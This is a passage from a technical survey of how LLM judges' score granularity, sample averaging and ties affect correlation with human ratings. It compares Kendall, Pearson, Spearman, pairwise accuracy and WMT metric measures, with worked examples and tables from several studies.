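GPT-4o's most likely score produced more ties when the scale had eleven times as many possible scores, probably because the model prefers round numbers. When GPT-4o reasoned first on MT-Bench, multiples of five received an average probability of 0.036, while the numbers immediately next to them received 0.002. The most likely score is therefore often a round number, but the mean also depends on the probabilities of all the other scores.

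The benefit for correlation is probably smaller than the benefit for accuracy. The formula for coarse scales implies that a judge that uses nine values well already keeps about 98% or 99% of its Pearson correlation, so fractional scores could add only 1% or 2%. A judge that uses only three of the nine values could gain about 10%.

### How reasoning changes the distribution

Wang and colleagues also found that reasoning before the score narrows the judge's distribution. On RewardBench with the nine-point scale, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores was about 0.8 points without reasoning and 0.3 with it. After reasoning, the judge puts nearly all the probability on one score, so using the mean instead of the mode helps less. For Llama, the mean's advantage on RewardBench was 7.1 percentage points without reasoning and 3.1 with it.

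Across four judges that scored RewardBench responses one at a time, dropping the reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points when the mean score was used, but by only 1.4 points when the mode was used. The gain with the mean came mainly from the smaller models, and GPT-4o gained 0.6 points.

The narrowing occurs because the researchers generated only one analysis, by greedy decoding, so the score probabilities leave out the variation between analyses. Repeated sampling includes that variation. This may be why reasoning made almost no difference to the mean of five samples in Yamauchi and colleagues' main test, where GPT-4o reached 0.666 with reasoning and 0.664 without. Their detailed scoring criteria may also have made reasoning less important.

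The spread of a judge's scores partly tracks disagreement among people, so it isn't purely noise either. Wang and colleagues compared the spread of GPT-4o's scores with the spread of several people's ratings of 1,000 chatbot responses. GPT-4o tended to be less certain about the responses that people disagreed on, with rank correlations of 0.24 for helpfulness, 0.32 for coherence and 0.36 for correctness. There was no relationship for complexity or verbosity.

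### Finer scores from inside the model

If coarse scores leave out information that a judge model has about a text, researchers should be able to recover it from the model's internal state. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* compares whole-number ratings on a ten-point scale with probability-weighted ratings (expected scores). Accuracy in the table is the average over ten sets of response pairs, with some preferences from people and others from GPT-4. Ties between whole-number ratings were broken at random. The last two columns give Pearson correlations with human ratings.

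| Judge | Rating | Accuracy on pairs | BiGGen-Bench | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | whole number | 74% | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Phi-4 | weighted | 80% | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | whole number | 76% | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | weighted | 80% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Selene-1 70B | whole number | 78% | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Selene-1 70B | weighted | 82% | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 14B | whole number | 74% | 0.47 | 0.45 |
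| Qwen3 14B | weighted | 64% | −0.06 | 0.29 |

For the first three judges, weighting raised accuracy on pairs by 4 to 6 points but did not consistently improve the correlation with human ratings. This fits the calculation above, in which a ten-point scale lowers correlation only slightly unless the judge leaves most of the scale unused, but still produces many ties. On MT-Bench, where people chose the preferred responses, the three judges gained only 2 or 3 points. Qwen3's weighted scores were much worse than its whole-number scores, so a model's token probabilities do not always give a usable expected score.

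The same study trained probes, small classifiers that predict quality from a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text). Phi-4's better probe and its weighted ratings both scored 80% on pairs. The probe's correlation with human ratings was slightly higher than that of the weighted ratings on BiGGen-Bench, at 0.49, but far lower on FLASK, at 0.33. Training the probes to separate good responses from bad ones may have pushed their scores towards the two extremes.

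In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the SummEval experts' ratings. They prompted Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B to score the 1,600 summaries, and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into simpler features, to find features that fired more often for good summaries or for bad ones. They trained each probe on 42 to 87 of these features from 1,280 summaries, then used it to predict the median expert rating for the other 320. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha with that median.

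| Quality | Gemma 3, own score | Gemma 3, probe | Qwen 3.5, own score | Qwen 3.5, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The probes agreed better with the experts in seven of eight cases, though the two gains for relevance could be due to chance. Neither extra score values nor less sampling noise explains the improvement. Each judge's score was its expected score rounded to a whole number from 1 to 5, and the probe also chose one of five ratings. The researchers calculated the judges' scores directly from the probabilities, so those scores had no sampling noise to remove.

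Some of the improvement came from learning how the experts use the scale. Their median fluency rating was 5 for 86% of summaries, while both judges were much harsher. To measure this effect, Haldar and colleagues trained another model on the same expert ratings, using only the judge's probabilities for the five scores. For fluency, that raised alpha to 0.38 for Gemma and 0.39 for Qwen, which closed most of the gap. The probes on activations still beat the best score based on the judge's output in seven of eight cases. The activations therefore seem to contain information about quality that averaging any number of scores would miss.

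Haldar and colleagues also compared the rounded expected score with the most likely score. Both have only five possible values and no sampling noise. Their alphas differed by no more than 0.005 for coherence, consistency and relevance, but the most likely score did worse for fluency.

### The control that would separate the two

The most direct test would average several samples and then round the result back to the original scale. The rounded average has less noise than a single sample but no more possible values. Yamauchi and colleagues' medians and majority votes come close to this, and Wang and colleagues' rounded mean is the same idea with the exact expected score in place of samples. Neither shows how a rounded average of sampled scores would correlate with human ratings. Gao and colleagues already have ten samples per text, so they could run the test without any new calls to a model:

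1. Correlate single random samples with the human scores, and average the result over the samples.
2. Average nine samples per text, round each average to a whole number, and correlate again. (An odd number of samples avoids averages that fall exactly halfway between two scores.)
3. Correlate the unrounded averages of the same nine samples.

The rise in agreement from step 1 to step 2 measures the effect of reducing noise without adding score values, and the further rise from step 2 to step 3 measures the effect of adding them. Step 1 uses a random sample rather than the greedy score so that the temperature is the same in every step.

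In the earlier example, with a reliability of 0.6 and a limit of 0.60, one sample correlates at 0.46 and the average of nine at 0.58. If the rounded averages are well spread across all five scores, the correlation after rounding is about 96% of 0.58, or 0.56, so most of the gain remains. If they fall on only three scores, it is about 90%, or 0.52, so half of the gain depends on the extra values.

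Plain rounding can exaggerate the importance of extra values, however, because averages vary less than single scores and so more of them round to the same number. A judge that gives 3, 4 and 5 in single samples might have nearly all its averages between 3.5 and 4.5, which would all round to 4. A fairer version would choose the cut points so that each score makes up the same share of the rounded averages as of the single samples.

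The same samples could also test the threshold at Gm = Gh. A researcher would average all nine samples each time, to keep the noise constant, and round the averages to 5, 9, 13 or 19 evenly spaced values. If matching the SummEval experts' 13 values matters, the correlation should rise up to 13 values and the trend should then change. The calculation for coarse scales predicts that most of the rise will come between 5 and 9 values, with no change in trend at 13.

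## How ties and the choice of correlation measure change the result

Averaging a judge's samples replaces many of its ties with small differences. Measures of agreement treat ties differently, so averaging can raise agreement under one measure and lower it under another.

### Four texts and two judges

Suppose people score four texts 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a coarse judge gives them 1, 1, 2 and 2. The judge ties two of the six pairs and puts the other four in the right order. Its Kendall correlation, *τ*<sub>b</sub>, is 0.816 and its Pearson correlation is 0.894. A finer judge gives the same texts 1.0, 1.2, 2.2 and 2.0, so it breaks the first tie correctly and the second wrongly. Its *τ*<sub>b</sub> is only 0.667, while its Pearson correlation is 0.877.

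If the finer judge broke both ties correctly, it would beat the coarse judge on both measures. Let *p* be the probability that it breaks a tie correctly, again with a gap of 0.2 between the two scores. On average, its correlations are then

$$\tau_b=\frac{2+4p}{6},\qquad r=\frac{1.8+0.4p}{\sqrt{5.2}}$$

A finer-grained judge has to be correct about 72% of the time to improve on the coarse judge's *τ*<sub>b</sub>, and about 60% of the time to improve on its Pearson's *r*. The table also includes three other measures.

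| Measure | Coarse judge | Finer judge, one tie broken correctly | Accuracy on ties needed to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs in the right order, ties count as wrong | 0.667 | 0.833 | above 0% |
| Share of pairs in the right order, ties count as half right | 0.833 | 0.833 | above 50% |
| Pearson's *r* | 0.894 | 0.877 | above 60% |
| Kendall's *τ*<sub>b</sub> | 0.816 | 0.667 | above 72% |
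| Spearman's *ρ* | 0.894 | 0.800 | above 74% |

For Pearson's *r*, how often the judge needs to be right depends on the gap between the two scores. With a gap of 0.02, it needs to be right only 51% of the time, because such a small error hardly affects the correlation. With a gap of 0.5, it needs to be right 74% of the time. Kendall's *τ*<sub>b</sub> does not depend on the size of the gap, so the threshold here is always 72%. The threshold for Spearman's *ρ* looks so high partly because there are only four texts, so swapping two neighbours changes the ranking a lot.

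### Why Kendall's *τ* can fall as scores become finer

The same calculation works for any number of texts. Let *t* be the share of pairs that the coarse judge ties. Among the other pairs, let *a* be the share it orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. If the human scores have no ties, its *τ*<sub>b</sub> is *a*√(1−*t*). Breaking all its ties with accuracy *p* changes this to *a*(1−*t*) + *t*(2*p*−1), which is an improvement only if

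$$p>\frac{1}{2}+\frac{a}{2}\times\frac{\sqrt{1-t}}{1+\sqrt{1-t}}$$

A judge often fails this test because the pairs it ties are the hardest to order. Suppose its underlying scores and the human scores both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.55, and the judge reports its scores as five equally common values. It then ties 20% of pairs and orders about 72% of the rest correctly. By the formula, it would have to order more than 60% of the tied pairs correctly to gain from breaking the ties, but its underlying scores order only about 56% of them correctly.

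| Measure | Five equally common scores | Underlying scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's *r* | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Spearman's *ρ* | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Kendall's *τ*<sub>b</sub> | 0.39 | 0.37 |

The underlying scores contain all the information in the coarse scores and more, but their *τ*<sub>b</sub> is lower. In this model, finer scores raise *τ*<sub>b</sub> only when the underlying correlation is well above 0.9.

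This largely explains why Gao and colleagues found flat Kendall curves. Averaging more samples should have raised *τ*<sub>b</sub> by reducing noise and lowered it by breaking ties, and the two effects could roughly cancel. Their simulation has no sampling noise, but Kendall's *τ* still changed little there while Pearson's *r* and Spearman's *ρ* rose. Broken ties may also explain some of the fall in *τ* that Stureborg and colleagues saw when they averaged GPT-4's scores on a 1–10 scale.

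Ties in the human scores make the problem worse. If human raters and the judge both tie two texts, *τ*<sub>b</sub> leaves the pair out. If the judge then separates them, the pair enters the denominator but can never count as correct.

In G-Eval, weighting GPT-4's scores by their probabilities slightly raised the average Spearman correlation but lowered Kendall's *τ* from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu and colleagues argue that the unweighted scores contain many ties, which count as neither right nor wrong, and that this can raise *τ* even if the judgments are no better. They therefore warn against comparing the unweighted version's *τ* with that of other metrics.

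Their results for the four SummEval qualities fit this explanation. The table sets them beside the experts' tie rates from Gao and colleagues' data.

| Quality | Pairs tied by experts | *ρ*, direct to weighted | *τ*, direct to weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 10% | 0.560 to 0.582 | 0.472 to 0.457 |
| Relevance | 13% | 0.511 to 0.547 | 0.444 to 0.433 |
| Fluency | 53% | 0.438 to 0.455 | 0.408 to 0.378 |
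| Consistency | 67% | 0.501 to 0.507 | 0.459 to 0.425 |

Kendall's *τ* fell about twice as much for fluency and consistency, where the experts' scores were tied for most pairs, as for coherence and relevance. Spearman's *ρ* rose for all four, so the weighted scores seem to contain extra information about quality. These differences are small, however, and Chiang and Lee had difficulty reproducing the GPT-4 results, which is a reason for caution.

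With GPT-3.5, weighting raised Spearman's *ρ* by 0.055 but Kendall's *τ* by only 0.003. A researcher who reported only *τ* would conclude that weighting had almost no effect.

### Why system-level correlations hardly change

If a judge scores each of a system's 100 texts once on a 1–5 scale, the system's average can already take 401 values, so repeated sampling is not needed to make the average finer.

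Averaging over texts also removes most of the random noise. Suppose the random error in one sampled score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the expected scores of a system's texts have a standard deviation of 0.6. The reliability of one score within that system is 0.59, so by the earlier noise formula, averaging many samples per text could raise an item-level correlation by up to 30%. For the mean of 100 texts, the standard deviation of the error falls to 0.05 points. If the systems' expected means have a standard deviation of 0.4, the reliability of the observed means is already 0.985. More samples per text could raise a system-level correlation of 0.92 only to about 0.93.

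Gao and colleagues' figures for judges on the 1–5 scale show this difference. Each cell gives two Pearson correlations with human scores, the first for greedy scores and the second for ten-sample averages. Both correlations are averaged over the study's sets of human scores.

| Judge | System-level | Global | Item-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.86 to 0.88 | 0.35 to 0.41 | 0.21 to 0.25 |
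| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.92 to 0.92 | 0.51 to 0.55 | 0.31 to 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 to 0.91 | 0.50 to 0.54 | 0.32 to 0.35 |

A small gain would also be hard to detect in system-level correlations. With 16 systems, a correlation of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.04. Kendall's *τ* doesn't change unless two systems swap places or move into or out of a tie.

On the 1–10 scale, however, GPT-3.5 Turbo's system-level correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.88, probably because greedy scores have errors that don't cancel across texts. If one system's summaries have expected scores near 3.7 and another's near 4.2, the judge may give almost all of them a greedy score of 4. The two systems then get nearly the same average, even though hundreds of averages are possible, whereas sampling can reveal the difference in their expected scores.

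### Giving credit for correct ties

A tie can be the right answer. In translation data, two translations without errors both get a perfect score, and a good judge should tie them too. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, argue that the versions of Kendall's *τ* in common use handle such cases badly. They propose a measure, pairwise accuracy, that gives credit for correct ties:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{eq}=\frac{C+T_{xy}}{C+D+T_x+T_y+T_{xy}}$$

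*T*<sub>xy</sub> is the number of pairs that both the judge and the humans tie, and the other counts are the same as in *τ*<sub>b</sub>. The denominator is the total number of pairs, so the result is the share of pairs on which the judge and the humans agree.

An example with six translations, similar to one that Deutsch and colleagues use, shows the difference. People score the translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One judge gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which gets one pair wrong. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which misses all six human ties. Their *τ*<sub>b</sub> values are almost identical (0.78 and 0.77), but their pairwise accuracies are 0.93 (14 of 15 pairs) and 0.60 (9 of 15).

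Kendall's *τ*<sub>b</sub> can also reward ties when researchers calculate it separately for each source sentence. If a judge gives every translation of a sentence the same score, *τ*<sub>b</sub> is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. If researchers leave these sentences out of the average, a judge can raise its result by tying all the translations that are hard to rank for a given sentence.

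Pairwise accuracy creates a new problem for judges with very fine scores, which almost never produce an exact tie. Deutsch and colleagues therefore add a procedure called tie calibration:

1. Choose a threshold ε, and count two translations as tied if the judge's scores for them differ by no more than ε.
2. Calculate the pairwise accuracy.
3. Repeat this for the other possible thresholds, using the score differences that occur in the data.
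4. Keep the threshold that gives the highest accuracy.

Suppose people score four translations 3, 3, 4 and 5, and the judge's average scores are 3.1, 3.3, 3.9 and 4.6. With ε = 0, the judge ranks the second translation above the first, where people scored them equally, and gets the other five of the six pairs right. With ε = 0.2, the judge's scores for those two count as tied, and all six pairs are right. Raising ε to 0.6 adds a false tie between the second and third translations, so accuracy drops to five out of six. Calibration would therefore set ε to 0.2.

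The calibrated ties are not transitive. With ε = 0.2, a score of 1.2 is tied with both 1.0 and 1.4, but 1.0 and 1.4 are not tied with each other.

Calibration also affects how much a judge seems to gain from sampling. If a judge gives one whole-number score from 1 to 5, calibration cannot break its existing ties, and can add more only by treating neighbouring scores as equal. Averages of ten samples can differ by as little as 0.1, so calibration can keep the useful differences and treat many of the others as ties. Some of the apparent gain from sampling may therefore come from choosing a good threshold, especially if researchers tune it on the same human scores they use for the final result.

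### How human ties can hide a gain

Junczys-Dowmunt notes that combining ten runs of GEMBA-MQM V2 also reduces ties, which are common because MQM scores are sums of a few fixed penalties. His WMT24 results use tie-calibrated accuracy for segments, comparing only translations of the same source. They include a metric that sees the source text but not the translation, so it must give all translations of a segment the same score. Its accuracy therefore equals the share of pairs to which human raters gave equal scores.

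| Language pair | Accuracy from tying every pair | Single runs | Ten runs combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 0.429 | 0.534–0.541 | 0.550 |
| Japanese–Chinese | 0.435 | 0.544–0.555 | 0.557 |
| English–Spanish | 0.680 | 0.685–0.688 | 0.688 |

In English–Spanish, people tied 68% of pairs, so a metric that gave every translation the same score would reach an accuracy of about 0.68. The most accurate metric in the comparison reached only 0.689, which leaves little room for a judge to show any benefit from sampling. The gain is easier to see in English–German, where people tied fewer pairs.

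### Objections to pooling different texts

Global grouping avoids some of these problems by correlating all the scores at once, but it can raise a judge's correlation for the wrong reasons. Perrella and colleagues (2024), cited by Gao and colleagues, built deliberately limited "sentinel" metrics to test measures of agreement. They found that both pooling all translations and correlating scores within each system can be unfair.

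*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes three metrics trained on past human scores. One takes only the translation as input, one only the source text, and one only a reference translation. The source-only metric can learn that sentences that are harder to translate tend to get lower scores. This helps it predict human scores across different sentences, but it can't distinguish good and bad translations of the same sentence.

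*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* compares four measures of agreement. A metric that was given only the source text ranked 25th under three of them. Under the fourth, it ranked 13th, with a correlation of 0.262, ahead of metrics that were given the translations.

Comparing only translations of the same sentence removes this advantage, but the metric that uses only the translation still ranked sixth under tie-calibrated accuracy, compared with 16th under another measure. It may detect awkward wording, but it can't check whether the meaning is right. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* proposes correlating the differences between pairs of scores instead. This uses the size of each difference as well as its direction, so mistakes on near-ties matter less.

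### What translation contests use

WMT dropped Pearson's correlation from its main results in 2024. For the 2025 contest, Lavie and colleagues used soft pairwise accuracy for whole systems and tie-calibrated accuracy for segments, comparing translations of the same source.

Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, introduced soft pairwise accuracy to replace a simpler count of how many pairs of systems a metric puts in the right order. That count has its own granularity problem: 16 systems form 120 pairs, so only 121 results are possible, and different metrics often get exactly the same one. The soft version compares how confident the human scores and the metric are about each pair:

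$$\mathrm{SPA}=1-\text{average of }|p_{\text{human}}-p_{\text{metric}}|$$

Each *p* is the p-value from a statistical test of whether one system is better than the other. Suppose the human scores clearly favour system A (*p* = 0.02), while the metric favours it only slightly (*p* = 0.40). The simple count would give the metric full credit for this pair, but soft pairwise accuracy gives it 0.62.

In the 2025 results, large LLM judges led the rankings for whole systems, but three older metrics that compare translations with a reference, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, took the top places for individual segments. Lavie and colleagues call this surprising and say it needs more analysis. A judge's success at ranking systems doesn't show that it can rank individual translations.

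WMT (2026) planned to compare metrics with human scores from 0 to 100, again for both segments and whole systems. It planned to rank the metrics by correlation and announce the exact measures later.

Other contests still use Kendall's *τ*<sub>b</sub>. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track* uses it to test whether metrics can pick the best translation of a single source, and uses soft pairwise accuracy to evaluate metrics on whole systems. Averaging the same judge samples could therefore improve a team's result under WMT's segment measure and worsen it under IWSLT's.

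### Which measures give the most consistent results

Gao and colleagues tested how well each of the 12 common measures tells two evaluators apart. They randomly swapped the two sets of scores text by text, 1,000 times, and counted how often the difference in correlation was larger than the real one. They then averaged the resulting p-values over all pairs of evaluators. A lower average means the measure separates evaluators more clearly.

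The second test splits the inputs into random halves 1,000 times, ranks all 32 evaluators on each half and calculates Kendall's *τ* between the two rankings. A higher *τ* means the ranking depends less on which inputs are used. Each cell below gives the average p-value, then the consistency of the rankings.

| Grouping | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 0.107; 0.774 | 0.118; 0.770 | 0.125; 0.753 |
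| Input-level | 0.128; 0.768 | 0.150; 0.738 | 0.149; 0.739 |
| Item-level | 0.168; 0.653 | 0.180; 0.643 | 0.192; 0.618 |
| System-level | 0.136; 0.698 | 0.339; 0.485 | 0.381; 0.486 |

Pearson's *r* with global grouping came first on both tests. Gao and colleagues summarise the order of the groupings, from best to worst, as global, input-level, item-level and system-level, and that of the coefficients as Pearson, Spearman and Kendall. System-level Pearson is an exception because it did better than all three item-level measures.

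Global grouping can give consistent results that are not valid, because it can reward a judge for recognising difficult inputs. The sentinel metrics benefit from this. Input-level Pearson was nearly as consistent (0.768 against 0.774) and compares only outputs for the same input, so it is a good alternative when the judge has to choose between those outputs.

Outliers can also distort Pearson's *r*, a problem that rank-based measures largely avoid. Gao and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Mathur and colleagues in which a single outlier system distorted the system-level Pearson correlation. MQM scores may cause a similar problem for segments, because MQM deducts 25 points for a garbled translation but only 1 or 5 for most errors.

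### Separate tests for broad levels and small differences

In their 2025 framework, Hu and colleagues replace the single correlation with two tests. The "global perspective" asks whether a judge puts texts at the right broad level of quality, such as a 2 or a 4 out of 5. It uses linearly weighted kappa:

$$\kappa=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}|i-j|\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}|i-j|\,E_{ij}}$$

*O*<sub>ij</sub> is the share of texts that people rate *i* and the judge rates *j*, and *E*<sub>ij</sub> is the share expected by chance. Rating a 5 as a 3 counts as twice the disagreement of rating it as a 4. Unlike a correlation, kappa falls if a judge is always a point too harsh.

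The "local perspective" test, described earlier, measures how often a judge gives the better of two neighbouring texts a higher score, and it always counts a tie as wrong.

Averaging samples should affect the two tests differently. Kappa compares categories, so a researcher has to convert the averages back to the original levels. This removes the extra values, so averaging can improve kappa only by leading to a better choice of level. In the local test, breaking a tie can only help, even if the judge breaks it at random.

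Hu and colleagues first tried both tests on SummEval with seven judges. The table shows how four of the judges ranked among the seven on each measure.

| Judge | Rank by kappa | Rank by neighbouring pairs | Rank by Pearson | Rank by Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Phi-4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Gemma 2 ranked first at comparing neighbours but fifth at choosing the right level. All seven judges scored between 0.807 and 0.842 on neighbours, so the gaps in that ranking are small. Kappa varied much more, from 0.114 to 0.342.

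### Choosing a measure

A developer choosing the best of several systems should use a system-level measure, such as soft pairwise accuracy. If the test includes enough texts, one score per text is often sufficient, and money for extra samples may be better spent on more texts.

Choosing the best of several answers to the same prompt requires a measure that compares only those answers. Input-level Pearson works well if large differences matter more than small ones, and pairwise accuracy is easier to interpret if only the order matters. Hu and colleagues recommend their local test for labelling pairs of answers as training data, where the judge has to notice small differences.

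Whether to give credit for correctly predicted ties depends on what the human ties mean. Deutsch and colleagues' approach suits MQM data, because a tie between two translations with no marked errors is meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that ties on a 1–5 scale may be less trustworthy, since a rater may give two texts a 4 only because the scale has no score between 4 and 5.

Other uses, such as keeping only training examples rated 4 or above, depend on the score itself. Hu and colleagues recommend their global test for these uses, since a judge with a high correlation could still rate most of the good examples below 4.

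Tests of whether repeated sampling helps should also report the judge's tie rate for single samples and for averages. Pearson's *r* and *τ*<sub>b</sub> are most useful together. If *r* rises while *τ*<sub>b</sub> stays flat and ties become rarer, the averages may well be better. Accuracy on the pairs that are no longer tied will then show whether the judge orders them better than chance.

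## What happens when the judge's scores are finer than the human scores

An LLM judge can have more possible scores than the human raters. Averaging four samples on a 1–5 scale gives 17 possible scores, while averaging the ratings of SummEval's three experts gives 13. A single score from 0 to 100 can take 101 values. Gao and colleagues make no prediction for a judge whose Gm exceeds Gh.

If averaging works by reducing noise, the correlation should keep rising past Gh by smaller and smaller amounts, with no sudden change at Gh itself. If finer scores add little or do harm, the correlation should level off or fall once the judge's scores are finer than the human scores.

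### Ten samples on three scales

Gao and colleagues collected greedy scores and ten-sample averages from three judges on three scales. The table shows how each result changed from the greedy score to the ten-sample average. The correlations are Pearson's *r* with global grouping. They and the tie rates are averages over 30 sets of human scores.

| Judge | Scale | Possible scores | Pearson's *r* | Pairs the judge ties |
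|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1–5 | 5 to 41 | 0.35 to 0.41 | 49% to 14% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1–10 | 10 to 91 | 0.35 to 0.41 | 46% to 10% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0–100 | 101 to 1,001 | 0.38 to 0.44 | 35% to 3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1–5 | 5 to 41 | 0.51 to 0.55 | 45% to 18% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1–10 | 10 to 91 | 0.53 to 0.56 | 28% to 6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0–100 | 101 to 1,001 | 0.55 to 0.58 | 22% to 2% |
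| GPT-4o | 1–5 | 5 to 41 | 0.50 to 0.54 | 43% to 16% |
| GPT-4o | 1–10 | 10 to 91 | 0.53 to 0.56 | 27% to 5% |
| GPT-4o | 0–100 | 101 to 1,001 | 0.55 to 0.58 | 21% to 2% |

The correlation rose in all nine rows, and the gains on the 0–100 scale were almost as large as those on the 1–5 scale. In 24 of the 30 sets, all except the WMT23 translations and the five WebNLG qualities, the human scores have fewer than 101 possible values. A judge's greedy score on the 0–100 scale can therefore already take more than Gh values in those sets, so reaching Gh can't explain any further gain.

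The published averages combine those 24 sets with the other six. But if the 24 had gained nothing, the other six would have had to gain about 0.15 each for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.30 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Those gains would be several times larger than any in the table, so some of the improvement almost certainly came from judges that had already passed Gh. The SummEval curves also kept rising after the judges had more possible scores than the experts.

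A judge with 101 possible scores is not necessarily finer than people in practice. GPT-4 Turbo's greedy scores on the 0–100 scale tied 22% of pairs, about the same as the human average of 21%. Four or five equally common scores would produce that many ties. By the formulas for coarse scales, using so few scores would reduce the correlation by roughly 2% to 7%, and the measured gain was about 5%. The gain could therefore be explained by finer scores or by less noise.

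The table shows no sign of harm from very fine scores. For all three judges, the averages with 1,001 possible values had the highest correlation. Stureborg and colleagues found slightly lower agreement for GPT-4's ten-sample averages on a 1–100 scale than on a 1–5 scale, but they used Kendall's *τ*, which penalises a judge for giving different scores to texts that people scored the same.

### How human ties limit a finer judge

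Suppose people tie a share *t* of all pairs. A judge never ties and puts every other pair in the right order. Then *C* is 1 − *t* of the pairs, *T*<sub>y</sub> is *t*, and *D* and *T*<sub>x</sub> are zero, so

$$\tau_b=\frac{1-t}{\sqrt{(1-t)\times 1}}=\sqrt{1-t}$$

A judge would reach 1 if it tied exactly the same pairs as people. The table gives the limit for a judge that never ties two items, using the human tie rates from Gao and colleagues. The two dialogue sets come from USR, a collection of chatbot replies that three people rated.

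| Human scores | Scale | Gh | Tied pairs | Highest *τ*<sub>b</sub> without judge ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG, correctness | 0–100 | 401 | 3% | 0.98 |
| SummEval, coherence | 1–5 | 13 | 10% | 0.95 |
| WMT23, overall quality | MQM | 251 | 11% | 0.94 |
| SummEval, relevance | 1–5 | 13 | 13% | 0.93 |
| Topical-Chat, understandable | 0–1 | 4 | 33% | 0.82 |
| SummEval, fluency | 1–5 | 13 | 53% | 0.69 |
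| SummEval, consistency | 1–5 | 13 | 67% | 0.57 |
| Persona-Chat, understandable | 0–1 | 4 | 84% | 0.40 |

Gao and colleagues do not define their tie rate, but it can be checked against the consistency scores. Of the 1,600 summaries, 1,306 share the top score, so the probability that two summaries picked at random both have it is (1,306/1,600)², or 67%. This matches the published rate, which suggests that the rate covers all pairs in the dataset, as global grouping does. For correlations within one article, the limit depends on the ties among that article's summaries.

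Because the maximum *τ*<sub>b</sub> is lower for consistency than for coherence, a value of 0.43 is about 75% of the maximum for consistency but only 45% for coherence. The maximum is higher if the judge also ties some of the pairs that people tie. A judge that tied half of those pairs on consistency could reach 0.70.

Spearman's *ρ* has a similar limit. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of texts with each human score, a judge without ties can reach at most

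$$\rho_{\max}=\sqrt{1-\sum_i p_i^3}$$

For consistency, 82% of summaries have the top human score, which limits Spearman's *ρ* to at most 0.68. Pearson's *r* has no such fixed limit, because the drop in *r* depends on how far apart the judge scores summaries whose human scores are tied. If the judge gave all 1,306 top-rated summaries scores between 4.9 and 5, *r* would barely fall.

### Whether human ties mean equal quality

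A human tie can reflect equal quality or only a coarse scale, and *τ*<sub>b</sub> penalises a judge for breaking either kind.

Most ties on consistency are probably real, because if neither of two summaries contradicts its article, they are equally consistent. Coherence has no such natural maximum, so two summaries that both average 4 could easily differ in coherence.

In the USR data, the number of possible scores does not determine how often people tie. Raters gave each reply a 0 or a 1 for being understandable, which allows four possible averages in both Persona-Chat and Topical-Chat. They tied 84% of pairs in Persona-Chat but only 33% in Topical-Chat, perhaps because nearly all the Persona-Chat replies were understandable. The average score was 0.96 in Persona-Chat and 0.67 in Topical-Chat.

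The WebNLG ratings suggest that the scale matters too. Their averages were between 83% and 91% of the way up the scale, close to the 92% for fluency and consistency on SummEval. But people using WebNLG's 0–100 sliders tied only 1% to 5% of pairs, compared with 53% and 67% on SummEval. The tasks and raters also differ, so the scale may not explain the whole difference, but people with a fine scale evidently separate many texts that they might otherwise tie.

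Small differences between slider ratings aren't necessarily meaningful. Someone who rates two sentences 94 and 96 might reverse them the next day, and Hu and colleagues found no sign that differences of a third of a point on SummEval reflected quality. To test the judge's finer scores, a researcher could ask new raters to choose between texts that the original raters gave the same score. If the new raters agree with the judge's order clearly more than half the time, the judge has found differences that the original scores don't show.

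### How unreliable human scores limit the correlation

Human scores also contain random error. Let *R*<sub>k</sub> be the reliability of an average of *k* ratings, which is the correlation to expect with the average of *k* other people's ratings. Even a judge that perfectly predicted the average opinion of all possible raters could reach a correlation of only

$$r_{\max}=\sqrt{R_k}$$

The Spearman-Brown formula gives *R*<sub>k</sub> from the reliability of a single rating, just as it does for repeated samples from a judge.

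*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates this limit for data in which people disagree more about some items than others. The squared estimate predicts how well the human scores would correlate with those from a repeat of the same test. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses the square root of an intraclass correlation as the limit and notes that a model can occasionally exceed it by chance in a finite dataset.

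The limit on a model's correlation with human scores can be very low when there are few raters. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated images for how safe the places looked, and single ratings had a reliability of only 0.14. The limit was 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. The study's model reached a correlation of 0.26, which is 35% of the limit for the ratings available.

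Adding raters therefore raises both Gh and the limit on the correlation. Narayanan estimated the reliability of one SummEval expert and of all three. The table gives the resulting limits. The values for two experts come from the Spearman-Brown formula.

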